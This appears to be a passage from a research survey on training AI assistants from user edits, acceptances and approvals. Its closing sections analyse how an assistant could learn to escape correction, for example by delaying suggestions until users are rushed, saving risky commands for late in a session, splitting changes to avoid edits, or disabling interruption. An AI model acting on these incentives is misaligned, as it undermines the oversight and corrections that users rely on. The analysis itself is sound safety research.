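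Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on writing summaries and emails, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 played the user, whose preferences depended on the kind of document. For example, the user wanted bullet-point summaries of Wikipedia articles and informal emails to friends, with no closing. The assistant saw each document but was not told what kind it was. GPT-4 checked whether each draft satisfied the preference and edited it only if it did not. Without this check, GPT-4 always changed something, even if the draft was already satisfactory.

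The table shows the total edit cost in tokens, averaged over three runs. MPNET and BERT are models for measuring how similar contexts are.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, inferred from early rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt (MPNET) | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, five similar contexts (MPNET) | 32,974 | 10,058 |
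| CIPHER, five similar contexts (BERT) | 35,811 | 8,391 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

The best version of CIPHER reduced the edit cost by about a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Using one preference for everything made summaries worse than no learning, probably because a style that suits one kind of document is wrong for the others. CIPHER's summaries still needed about 165 tokens of editing each, compared with 33 when the assistant knew the true preference.

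A low edit cost did not always mean that CIPHER had identified the right preference. Gao and colleagues checked whether each inferred preference was closer to the true one than to the preferences for other kinds of document. For emails, the version with the lowest edit cost passed this check only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and did worst of the four versions they tried. The results varied a lot between runs, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat a falling edit cost as proof that an assistant has learned its user's preferences.

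Gao and colleagues also had three people edit summaries to fit a stated preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. This supports the results with the simulated user, but the researchers supplied the preferences, so it doesn't show whether CIPHER can discover a person's own taste.

### A theory of how users edit

Misra and colleagues study the case where the developer does train the model, and prove a result for each of the three signals. They describe users by an edit distribution, q(y′ | x, y), the probability that a user who receives draft y in context x turns it into y′. This includes empty edits, where the user leaves the draft unchanged. The theory makes two assumptions about this distribution.

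The first is the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Here π* is the best policy, which favours drafts that users change little. The equation formalizes the earlier premise that users can judge a draft and respond sincerely.

This assumption justifies using DPO on edits. DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one text beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Researchers usually apply it to two drafts from the same model, whereas here the user wrote one of the texts. Suppose the data contain a pair of texts, A and B. Either the model wrote A and a user changed it to B, or the model wrote B and a user changed it to A. Leaving out the context x, the probability that B is the edited version is

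π_ref(A) q(B | A) / [π_ref(A) q(B | A) + π_ref(B) q(A | B)]

By the balance equation, q(B | A) and q(A | B) are in the same proportion as π*(B) and π*(A), so the second pair can replace the first. The best policy π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(−c(y)/β), where c(y) is the expected edit cost. After this substitution, every term contains π_ref(A) π_ref(B), which cancels. The result is

σ( (c(A) − c(B)) / β )

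This is a Bradley–Terry model in which a text's score is the negative of its expected edit cost. (The paper omits β from its last line, which amounts to measuring cost in units of β.) If the expected cost is 3 for A and 1 for B, and β is 2, then B is the edited version in σ(1), or 73%, of such pairs.

The balance equation also requires edits to go in both directions, because the best policy gives some probability to every text the original model could write. If the model could have written either "Teusday" or "Tuesday", and users sometimes change "Teusday" to "Tuesday", then they must also sometimes change "Tuesday" to "Teusday". This is plausible for matters of taste, such as "Hi" and "Hello", but much less so for corrections of errors. Misra and colleagues give an example that satisfies the equation, but it assigns every non-empty edit the same cost, whatever its length, so it doesn't show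 that the equation can hold for a realistic edit distance.

The second assumption is that users have at least some minimum probability, γ, of turning any draft into the best response. Together with the balance equation, this implies what the paper calls a contraction property:

distance(edited texts, π*) ≤ (1 − γ) × distance(drafts, π*)

Distance here means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of texts. Suppose the drafts are 0.8 from the best policy and γ is 0.25. The edited texts are then at most 0.6 from it. If a new model imitated those texts perfectly and users edited its drafts, the distance would fall to at most 0.45. Misra and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that retrains on fresh edits in successively longer stages, and prove that its average shortfall tends to zero.

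How fast this happens depends on γ. A user may well produce the best response when the reply is three words long, but the probability of arriving at one particular text for a full-page email is likely to be tiny, which makes the guaranteed progress from each round of edits tiny too.

### What the theorems guarantee

For all three methods, halving the target error requires roughly four times as many edits. They differ in what else they require.

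The theorem on supervised fine-tuning includes an error term that more data cannot remove. With enough examples, the model learns to imitate the edited texts, which may fall short of the best response. This error is smaller when users are more likely to produce the best response, or when the original model was already close to the best policy.

DPO has no such remaining error, because it uses only the direction of the improvement. But it relies on the balance equation and on logged pairs that cover the relevant alternatives, and it needs more edits as that coverage gets poorer. For example, if the model has never written a bulleted list and no user has added one, the data contain no comparison to show whether users would like lists.

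Learning from cost requires neither assumption about how users edit. The amount of data it needs depends on how rarely the original model writes what the best policy would write, and on how complicated the cost function is. The theorem applies to a cautious version of the method, which assumes that each draft has the highest cost consistent with the data. This keeps the policy from favoring drafts that look low-cost only because nobody has tried them. The highest cost is impractical to compute in general, and Misra and colleagues did not include this step in their experiments.

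All three theorems measure success against π*. If no user ever corrects a certain flaw, it carries no penalty, so π* may have it too.

### Experiments with strong and weak users

To test the theory, Misra and colleagues used the same two writing tasks as Gao and colleagues. The assistant was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and a larger model, Qwen 3, simulated the user. The team collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each of two kinds of user. The strong user edited each draft to satisfy every preference on a list, while the weak user edited for only a random subset of them each time. Both would accept the same final text, but the strong user reaches it faster, which corresponds to a higher γ.

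Misra and colleagues then tested every trained assistant on 200 new tasks with a strong user. The table gives the average edit cost divided by draft length. This ratio can exceed 1 because users may insert more text than the draft contained. The last column gives the worst-case gap, the furthest each method fell behind the best method in any of the four settings.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Worst-case gap |
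|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.736 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.577 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.870 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.161 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.159 |

The results for supervised fine-tuning fit the theory well. On summaries, fine-tuning reduced the edit cost to 0.54 when the training edits came from a strong user, but only to 0.93, hardly better than no training, when they came from a weak one. DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning when the training user was weak, as the theory predicts.

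But the theory doesn't explain why DPO, with a cost of 1.08, did worse than no training when a strong user edited the summaries. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to trim the repetitions. The comparison may therefore reflect unstable training as well as how informative the edits were.

Adding the supervised loss to the DPO loss gave by far the best summaries. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, similarly found that preference training on human corrections of machine translations worked best after supervised training on the corrected texts. In Misra and colleagues' experiments, however, the combined loss gave almost no improvement on emails edited by a weak user.

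The last method in the table keeps all three trained models and treats the choice between them as a bandit problem, so the choice doesn't have to be made in advance. For each new task, it uses the model with the lowest score, which is the average edit cost so far minus a bonus for models it has seldom tried. Its worst-case gap of 0.159 was the smallest, but practically the same as the 0.161 for the combined loss. The two methods ranked in the same order when a different language model played the test user. The bandit depends entirely on edit cost, so it would also favour a model whose drafts drew fewer edits for some reason other than quality.

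The weak user was also easier to learn from than some real people would be. It ignored different preferences each time, so every preference appeared in some of its edits. A real person who never bothers to fix long sentences would leave no evidence in their edits that they prefer shorter ones.

### Edits by translators and doctors

Professional translators often correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. In *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), a team at Amazon tried to improve a new translation model with translators' corrections of an older system's output. Each correction improved on the old draft but kept many of its words and sentence structures. The new model could already translate better than the corrections in most respects, so imitating them risked making it worse.

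Dhaipule and colleagues measured the share of English-to-Hindi translations that passed seven automated quality checks. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrections raised that share by 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4, which is within the variation between runs. The corrected text was better than the old draft, so the preference was right. But DPO controls only how probable the correction is relative to the draft, and can make the correction more probable even when the new model would have produced a better translation.

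The team's own method, StalePO, tends to make both old texts less probable, especially the uncorrected one. It also penalises the model for moving away from its own translations and limits the change at each token. The method raised the pass rate by 14.9 points, and professional translators who judged a sample found a rise of 13.8. However, the share of translations that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points, or by 3.5 in the translators' judgement.

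These results are a strong argument against treating an edited text as the ideal answer. They also show that edits, like acceptances, go out of date when the model changes. Collecting new corrections for every version of the model is too expensive for a service that translates millions of passages a month.

Doctors' edits pose a different problem because doctors know things the model does not. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined records of 30,000 medical appointments for which an AI product had drafted the notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's input did not support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that nobody mentioned during the appointment. The edit is correct, but a model that learns to write such results without access to them is learning to make them up.

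The records were confidential, so Jeong and colleagues built a separate dataset to test the effect of training. Three small language models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match doctors' own summaries. Supervised fine-tuning on these edits made the models' summaries more like the doctors', but less faithful to the patients' notes. One model's average accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

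The remedy was to break each edit into the smallest changes that served a single purpose and undo those the notes did not support. Models trained on the filtered edits still produced summaries closer to the doctors', with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. They judged the model trained on unfiltered edits less faithful to the notes than the untrained model in eight cases, and the model trained on filtered edits at least as faithful as the untrained one in nine.

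The filter matched clinicians' judgements about whether the notes supported a change only about 78% of the time. Jeong and colleagues also tried removing edits that seemed to reflect a doctor's personal style, but this was less successful, partly because the filter matched experts' judgements about style only 52% of the time. Some of the edits it removed may have been useful.

The evidence on training comes from simulated edits, but the problem also appears in real edits, and not only in medicine. For example, a user who adds "as we agreed on the phone" to an email is using information the assistant cannot see.

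### What edit cost leaves out

Training on edit cost instead of the edited text would not solve this problem, and could make it worse. Suppose a doctor wants the note to include "temperature normal", but the model has no record of the temperature. If the draft leaves it out, the doctor inserts two words, so the edit cost is two. If the draft contains the invented phrase "temperature high", the doctor replaces one word, so the edit cost is one. Training on edit cost would therefore favour inventing a temperature, even if the invention were always wrong and the doctor always caught it.

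An edit's importance also has little to do with its length. If an email says a meeting is on Tuesday when it is on Thursday, correcting the day changes one token. Removing "I am writing to inform you that" deletes seven. An assistant trained on edit cost would be penalized seven times as much for the stiff opening as for the wrong day. The other two signals don't capture this difference in importance either. DPO records only that the corrected email is better, not how much better, and supervised fine-tuning treats "Thursday" as one more word to predict.

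Edit cost is also a poor measure of the user's effort, because the size of a change only roughly indicates how hard it is to check.

Dividing by the draft's length, as Misra and colleagues do, introduces another distortion. If a user changes two tokens in a ten-token draft, the cost is 0.2. If the draft contains ten more harmless tokens that the user leaves in, the cost falls to 0.1, although the draft is no better and takes longer to read.

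Small edits often concern minor matters. In the classroom trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked every message that LearnLM, Google's AI tutor, drafted for pupils. When they changed a message, the most common edit was a single character, and 17.7% of edits involved ten characters or fewer. Most of these small edits removed emojis or adjusted the style. Edit cost correctly gives such changes little weight, but it would give the same weight to correcting a minus sign in an equation.

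The tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged. Each has an edit cost of zero, whether the tutor thought the message was excellent, thought it was good enough, or missed a mistake in it.

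## Users who accept without checking or out of deference

An unchanged draft is good evidence of quality only if the user examined it and formed their own opinion of it.

Suppose a programmer accepts a function that contains a bug. They may have pressed Tab without reading it, which is inattention. They may have read the day's first 30 suggestions carefully and then stopped, which is fatigue. They may have accepted it intending to check it later, which is deferral. Or they may have read it and had a doubt, but assumed the assistant was probably right because it sounded confident or courteous, which is deference. The habit of trusting a machine over one's own judgement is called automation bias. All four cases produce the same keypress, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

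### How unexamined responses distort the acceptance rate

Let p be the probability that a user accepts a suggestion after examining it. Suppose that in a share e of cases the response has nothing to do with quality, and that the user then accepts with probability a. The developer observes an acceptance rate of

(1 − e)p + ea

If a poor suggestion has p = 0.10, with e = 0.3 and a = 0.9, the observed acceptance rate is 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34. An assistant with a 25% threshold will show this suggestion when it should withhold it, because about four in five acceptances come from people who did not judge it.

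If e and a are the same for every suggestion, the developer can correct for them. The observed rate still rises with p, so better suggestions rank higher. To keep a threshold of 25% for p, the developer can set the threshold for the observed rate at 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.27, or 44.5%. But the noise shrinks the differences between suggestions by 30%, so the developer needs roughly twice as many responses to detect them.

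But users probably leave some suggestions unchecked more often than others. Suppose they respond blindly to a short suggestion 10% of the time and accept it 60% of the time when they examine it. For a long suggestion, those rates are 70% and 30%. With the blind acceptance rate *a* still at 0.9, the observed acceptance rates are 0.63 for the short suggestion and 0.72 for the long one. Any threshold that lets the short suggestion through also lets the long one through, and training on acceptances would favour the long one.

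To undo this, the developer needs a separate estimate of e for each kind of suggestion. The formula for recovering p is

p = (observed rate − ea) / (1 − e)

When e is large, a small error in it changes the estimate of p a lot. If the developer sets e at 0.6 for the long suggestion instead of 0.7, the formula gives a p of 0.45 instead of 0.30.

### Rejections too fast to be judgements

People also reject suggestions without reading them. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) studied nine researchers and developers who used a VS Code plugin in their daily work. The study counted rejections within 0.3 seconds as blind, because its pilot studies had shown that people who reject that quickly have not read the suggestion.

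When the plugin made a suggestion after every keystroke, 453 of 5,193 rejections (8.7%) were blind. A delay fixed each day at between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds reduced this to 1.3%. A delay that adapted to the user reduced it to 0.36%, or three of 840 rejections. Across these three setups, the acceptance rate rose from 4.9% to 15.4% and then to 18.6%.

Blind rejections explain very little of that rise. Without them, the acceptance rate in the first phase would have been 5.3%. Many of the slower rejections may also have come from people who were still typing, and a suggestion made after a pause is based on more text. The three phases ran one after another with a small group of volunteers, so changes in their tasks or habits could also have contributed.

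Delaying suggestions makes rejections more informative, but it may not do the same for acceptances. The adaptive version of the delay is shorter when the user has recently accepted more suggestions. While someone is writing code, it settles towards 0.8 seconds if they accept everything and 1.4 seconds if they accept nothing. A user who accepts everything without reading it therefore gets suggestions sooner.

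Al Awad and colleagues did not count blind acceptances, and speed would be a poor way to identify them. *Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022) describes programmers who checked suggestions by "pattern matching", comparing the shape of the code with what they already had in mind. One who strongly preferred recursion immediately rejected a suggestion because it used a loop. Someone who knows exactly which line should come next can also accept it at a glance, and that acceptance is good evidence that the suggestion was right.

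### Approval fatigue

Coding agents often stop to ask for permission to run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, which suggests that they examine plans more closely.

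Anthropic tested whether users check what they approve, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Even if ordinary users are several times as vigilant, most of their approvals would be weak evidence of whether a command is safe.

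Because of the decline within a session, moving the threshold once also cannot correct the noise. If e rises during a session, suggestions that tend to come late, such as tests for finished code, will look better than equally good ones that come early.

A developer can estimate e and a with checks like Anthropic's, by planting some suggestions that any attentive user would reject and others that any attentive user would accept. Users accept the bad ones at a rate of ea and the good ones at a rate of (1 − e) + ea, so the difference is 1 − e. If the rates are 27% and 97%, then e is 0.3 and a is 0.9, as in the first example. If Anthropic's testers approved harmless commands as often as ordinary users approve prompts, the rates were 86.4% and 97%, and e was about 0.89.

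Planting bad suggestions to see whether users accept them has practical limits. Measuring the acceptance rate to within five percentage points takes about 300 checks, repeated for each kind of suggestion and each stage of a session. A planted bug in someone's real code could do damage unless the software removed it at once. People who know about the checks may also start looking for them, which could make them more attentive but would make the estimate wrong for everyone else. And if a user rejects an obviously destructive command, that shows they are looking at the suggestions, but not that they would notice a subtle mistake.

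Scrutiny may also decline over months. On GitHub, coding agents propose changes as pull requests, which a person reviews before adding them to a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the drop was larger among people whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points.

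Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents should have kept inspecting the code just as closely. But comments are an imperfect measure of inspection, since better code leaves less to comment on. The pull requests did not get smaller, and approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that neither fact rules out improvement in the agents. They also found that approval depended on a reviewer's experience and hardly at all on the date, but the two effects are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience as time passes.

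Other studies of pull requests give mixed results. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of agent-assisted pull requests, most of them without revision, and interprets this as a sign that the code was adequate. Most rejections had causes other than inadequate code, such as another developer having already made the change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies disagree on whether agents' pull requests are accepted more or less often than people's. It also cites two studies of agents' pull requests that reviewers merged without comment. Neither found that code quality explained why, so silent approval is weak evidence that the code is good.

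People who are generally careful still sometimes approve actions without checking them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so warning people about the risks may not be enough. The developers were volunteers who reported their own habits, and the true figure could be higher if people are reluctant to admit carelessness.

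Approving without looking can also be a deliberate way of working. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an analysis of millions of interactions in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to watch for trouble instead of checking everything in advance, so their interruptions are probably better evidence than their approvals. A reward based on approvals alone would leave out the interruptions.

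### Accepting now and checking later

In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers labelled their own Copilot sessions, and one label was for deferring thought about a suggestion. Some programmers accepted code to see it in normal colouring instead of grey. Others accepted it to see where it was leading, for example when Copilot wrote a class one line at a time and an early line called a method that did not exist yet.

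When programmers put off thinking about a suggestion, they accepted it 98% of the time, compared with 34% overall. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they checked first. Deferral was common but did not account for most acceptances, since programmers applied the "deferring thought" label 61 times and accepted about 350 suggestions.

Mozannar and colleagues found that the suggestions people deferred checking averaged 76 characters and the others 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had expected people to defer checking longer suggestions. The short and long suggestions in the noise model therefore illustrate what can go wrong, but the deferral data are not evidence that length is the cause in practice.

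Because deferral inflates the acceptance rate, Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after, say, ten minutes. Later data suggest that this measure would differ a lot from the acceptance rate. Among the 1,141 developers in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, 31% of accepted completions were abandoned within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. The researchers selected files that seemed to contain edits to the accepted code, so the share for all acceptances may be lower. A ten-minute wait would also be practical, since each of Cursor's training cycles already takes much longer.

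Persistence works well for deferral because the user does eventually judge the suggestion. It works less well for inattention, because someone who never reads a suggestion has no reason to delete it unless something goes wrong. Return to the short suggestion with an acceptance rate of 0.63 and the long one with 0.72. Blind acceptances of unsuitable text make up 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036 of responses to the short suggestion and 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.441 of responses to the long one. If users later discover and delete a share d of these, the persistence rates are

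short: 0.63 − 0.036d

long: 0.72 − 0.441d

The short suggestion does better only if d is above about 22%. For programmers, d may well be that high, because faulty code often fails when they run it. A writer who sends an email without reading it may never discover the problem, and cannot delete the text once it is sent. The high share of AI-inserted text that writers keep therefore does not prove that they are happy with it.

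A deletion can be misleading too. A programmer may use a suggestion to try out an approach, learn from it and then replace it with something better. Over longer periods, programmers also change code because the project itself has changed.

The survival of agents' code in a project is hard to interpret. *Will It Survive?* (2026) describes a study by Xia and Miller of 182 projects, in which agents' code lasted about as long as human code but needed more corrective maintenance, so code that survives is not necessarily sound. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found no evidence that agents' code needs more fixes, and found that conclusions about how long it lasts depend on how researchers measure survival. It also found no difference between code by the agent Devin and human code in the same projects, in any of 22 analyses. But with only 31 such projects, it could detect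 a difference only if developers changed Devin's code at less than a third or more than three times the rate of human code.

### Deference

A user can read every suggestion, answer sincerely and still give the developer no information. Suppose a programmer believes that an assistant is right 90% of the time. The programmer's own check raises a doubt about 70% of wrong suggestions, but also about 20% of right ones. After a doubt, the probability that the suggestion is right is

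0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.72

If the programmer accepts any suggestion they think is more likely right than wrong, they accept this one and every other one. Their doubts contain information about quality, but none of it reaches the assistant. If they had only 60% trust in the assistant, the same doubt would lower their estimate that the suggestion is right to 30%, and they would reject it.

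Deference of this kind, unlike carelessness, can be reasonable for the individual. But the developer then treats the acceptance as independent confirmation, when it mostly reflects the trust the user already had. A confident tone can also raise acceptance if users take it as a sign of accuracy. In this example, a change of wording that raised trust from 60% to 90% would raise the acceptance rate to 100% without improving the suggestions.

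People can misjudge work they have done with an AI. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Neither this experiment nor the sepsis study, in which wrong advice put people off good treatments, isolates deference to a confident tone. The participants who wrote code may have overlooked the weaknesses, and those in the sepsis study may have lacked the knowledge to overrule the AI.

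People can also be wrong about how much an assistant helps them. De Moor and colleagues cite evidence that acceptance rates correlate strongly with how productive developers feel. They also cite a trial in which experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. If acceptance mainly follows how productive people feel, a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that they get more done.

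A longer delay does not help with deference, because the user has already read the suggestion. Persistence helps only if a later event, such as a failed test, exposes the mistake. Planted errors can show how often people defer if the errors are subtle enough that users doubt the suggestion but can't be sure it is wrong.

### Counting only clear approval

Developers can also stop treating silence as approval. The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, explains how it does this in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). It collected 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and senior software engineers at its company. A language model then labelled each user message as positive, negative or neutral about what the assistant had just done, according to rules such as these:

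- Moving on to a new task is neutral. So is "okay", whether it stands alone or leads into a new task.
- "Looks good" is positive. So is building on something specific in the assistant's output, such as calling a function it wrote.
- An error message that the user got by running the assistant's code is negative, even without a complaint.
- A message that approves one part and points out a mistake in another is negative.

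Excluding the first message of each conversation, 76.6% of messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. About 14,000 of the 410,000 messages were positive. A system that treated every message without a complaint as approval would have counted more than 20 times as many positive messages.

The labelling model also recorded whether the user's opinion was fair. Under the rules, a message that approves work with obvious faults is a "dangerous sample" and must not serve as a positive example. This gives some protection against deference, but the labelling model reads only the conversation, with most of the technical output removed, so it will probably miss many of the faults that the user missed.

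Even users who explicitly approve may not have checked anything. The Qwen Team's examples of positive messages include "do it" and telling the assistant to go ahead with a plan. These users approved a proposal before seeing the result. They may have considered the proposal carefully, given how often Claude Code's users reject plans, but their approval is not evidence that the finished code works.

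Training on the labels improved the model. The Qwen Team compared ordinary fine-tuning on the conversations with a method that makes the assistant's responses more probable if users approved of them and less probable if users objected. The share of problems the model solved rose from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal test. This is good evidence that users' reactions contain useful information. But the Qwen Team did not try the same method with silence counted as approval, so it is unclear how much the strict rules contributed. There were nearly six times as many negative messages as positive ones, so most of the signal came from complaints, which users make only about faults they notice.

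Programmers accept autocomplete suggestions with a keypress rather than words. The closest equivalent would be to treat pressing Tab as neutral and wait for the programmer to use the accepted code, for example by calling the function or running its tests. This reward would arrive later, cover fewer suggestions, and still miss faults that the tests do not catch.

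## Assistants that learn to avoid rejection and editing

Careless or deferential users weaken the signal however the assistant behaves. Training can weaken it further, because an assistant that gets less reward when users correct it can get more by avoiding correction. It could do this by writing better suggestions, but also by staying silent on hard tasks, asking a question instead of making a change, or holding a suggestion back until the user is too busy to edit it. The last three violate the third premise, that the assistant can change the user's response only by being more useful, even though none of them requires deceiving the user into approving.

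### Learning from interruptions

Researchers first studied this problem in machines that people sometimes have to stop. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Fetching a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner still wants the boxes brought in.

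A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as would be best if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. In state s, the robot follows

θI(s) · π_INT + (1 − θI(s)) · π

where π is its own policy, π_INT is the behaviour people impose on it, and I(s) is the chance that the state calls for an interruption. The factor θ stays below 1 during training, so that the robot still sometimes experiences the results of its own choices. The formula has the same shape as the mixture policy for users who follow only some suggestions, except that here the person overrides the machine.

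Deleting every episode in which someone interrupted can lead the learner to choose a worse action that causes more interruptions. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example. Ignoring discounting, action b is worth 1/2 and action a is worth 1/3. Action a sometimes leads to a state in which people always interrupt. If the developer deletes those episodes, only the good outcomes of a remain in the data, so its estimated value rises to 2/3 and the learner switches from b to a.

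*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of safe interruptibility. A simulated robot crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, but on the way it enters a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. It can take a longer route over a button that disables the interruption, and the policy with the highest reward does so.

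### Edits as changes to the assistant's action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised these cases. Their modified-action MDP has the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards, plus a function

P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the learner's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP this is just π(a | s). Here the policy the learner chose (the virtual policy) can differ from the behaviour that results (the empirical policy). The reward depends on the action that takes effect.

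A user's edit fits this definition. The assistant chooses draft y, the user turns it into y′, and y′ is what goes into the document. With the edit distribution q from Misra and colleagues' theory, the probability that text y′ takes effect in context x is

P_A(y′ | π, x) = Σ_y π(y | x) · q(y′ | x, y)

An empty edit leaves the action unchanged. *Discovering Agents* (2022) describes the same model as one in which a human can override the agent's decisions, and notes that an agent that ignores how the overrides work will generally get a lower reward. Whether the user would also be worse off depends on what the reward measures.

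### Which algorithms adapt to edits

In an ordinary MDP, the main objectives in reinforcement learning all lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that these objectives can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

Direct reward maximisation compares whole policies by the reward they earn. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variations of a policy and move towards those that score well. The score includes the effect of every modification, so the resulting policy adapts to those modifications.

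Q-learning instead estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that follows when action a takes effect in state s and the learner behaves optimally afterwards. It looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state s′. The equation does not include P_A, so its solution is the same as if nobody ever modified an action.

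Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of a particular next action. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the action its policy would choose next, and ignores modifications just as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually takes effect next, so it accounts for modifications to later actions but not to its present one. Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to whether an algorithm learns from its own current policy, but Virtual Sarsa learns from its current policy and still ignores modifications.

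The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a writing assistant has a paragraph ready, and an automated grader scores the finished text. If the assistant suggests the paragraph now, the user edits it and the grader scores the result 6. If the assistant waits, it takes a penalty of 1. By then the user is rushing to finish and accepts the same paragraph unedited, and the grader scores it 10.

- Reward maximisation compares what each choice actually brings, which is 6 for suggesting now and 10 − 1 = 9 for waiting. It waits.
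- Q-learning gives the original paragraph a value of 10, because that is its score when it takes effect. Waiting is worth 9, so it suggests the paragraph now. The user edits it, and the assistant earns 6 every time.

Empirical Sarsa also suggests now, because the edit affects only its present action. But suppose that one step earlier the assistant had to schedule the review for either the morning, when the user edits, or the evening, when the user does not, and that choosing the evening reduced its reward by 1. Empirical Sarsa would value the morning at 6 and the evening at 9, so it would choose the evening. Q-learning would value the morning at 10 and choose the morning.

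Q-learning can learn the value of 10 only if the unedited paragraph sometimes takes effect in the morning. Langlois and Everitt's convergence proof requires every action to take effect infinitely often in every state. If the user edits the paragraph every time, the assistant may never learn the original's value.

Waiting leaves the user with a better document if the grader is right that the user's edits make the text worse. But if the user is correcting a mistake that the grader overlooks, waiting removes the correction. An assistant with this kind of reward has a reason to avoid edits only where the grader and the user disagree, which is also where the edits matter most as a check on the grader.

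Ignoring modifications can also teach an assistant to write better drafts when the user's edits raise the score. Suppose a careless draft is worth 4 and the user always improves it to a version worth 9. Reward maximisation gives the assistant no reason to write the better version itself, since both choices end at 9. Q-learning ignores the edit and values the careless draft at 4 and the better version at 9, so the assistant learns to write the better version.

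### Two incentives to escape correction

Langlois and Everitt describe two ways a learner can work against modifications. A learner has an adversarial state incentive if it prefers policies that lead to states where modifications constrain it less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it gains by preventing the modification at the current step, for example by choosing actions that don't trigger a constraint.

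A writing assistant that scheduled reviews for the evening would be following a state incentive, as would a coding agent that saved its riskiest commands for late in a session, when Anthropic's testers were less likely to refuse them. An assistant that split a doubtful change into pieces too small for anyone to bother editing would be following a policy incentive. Reward maximisation allows both incentives, Empirical Sarsa allows only the state incentive, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa allow neither.

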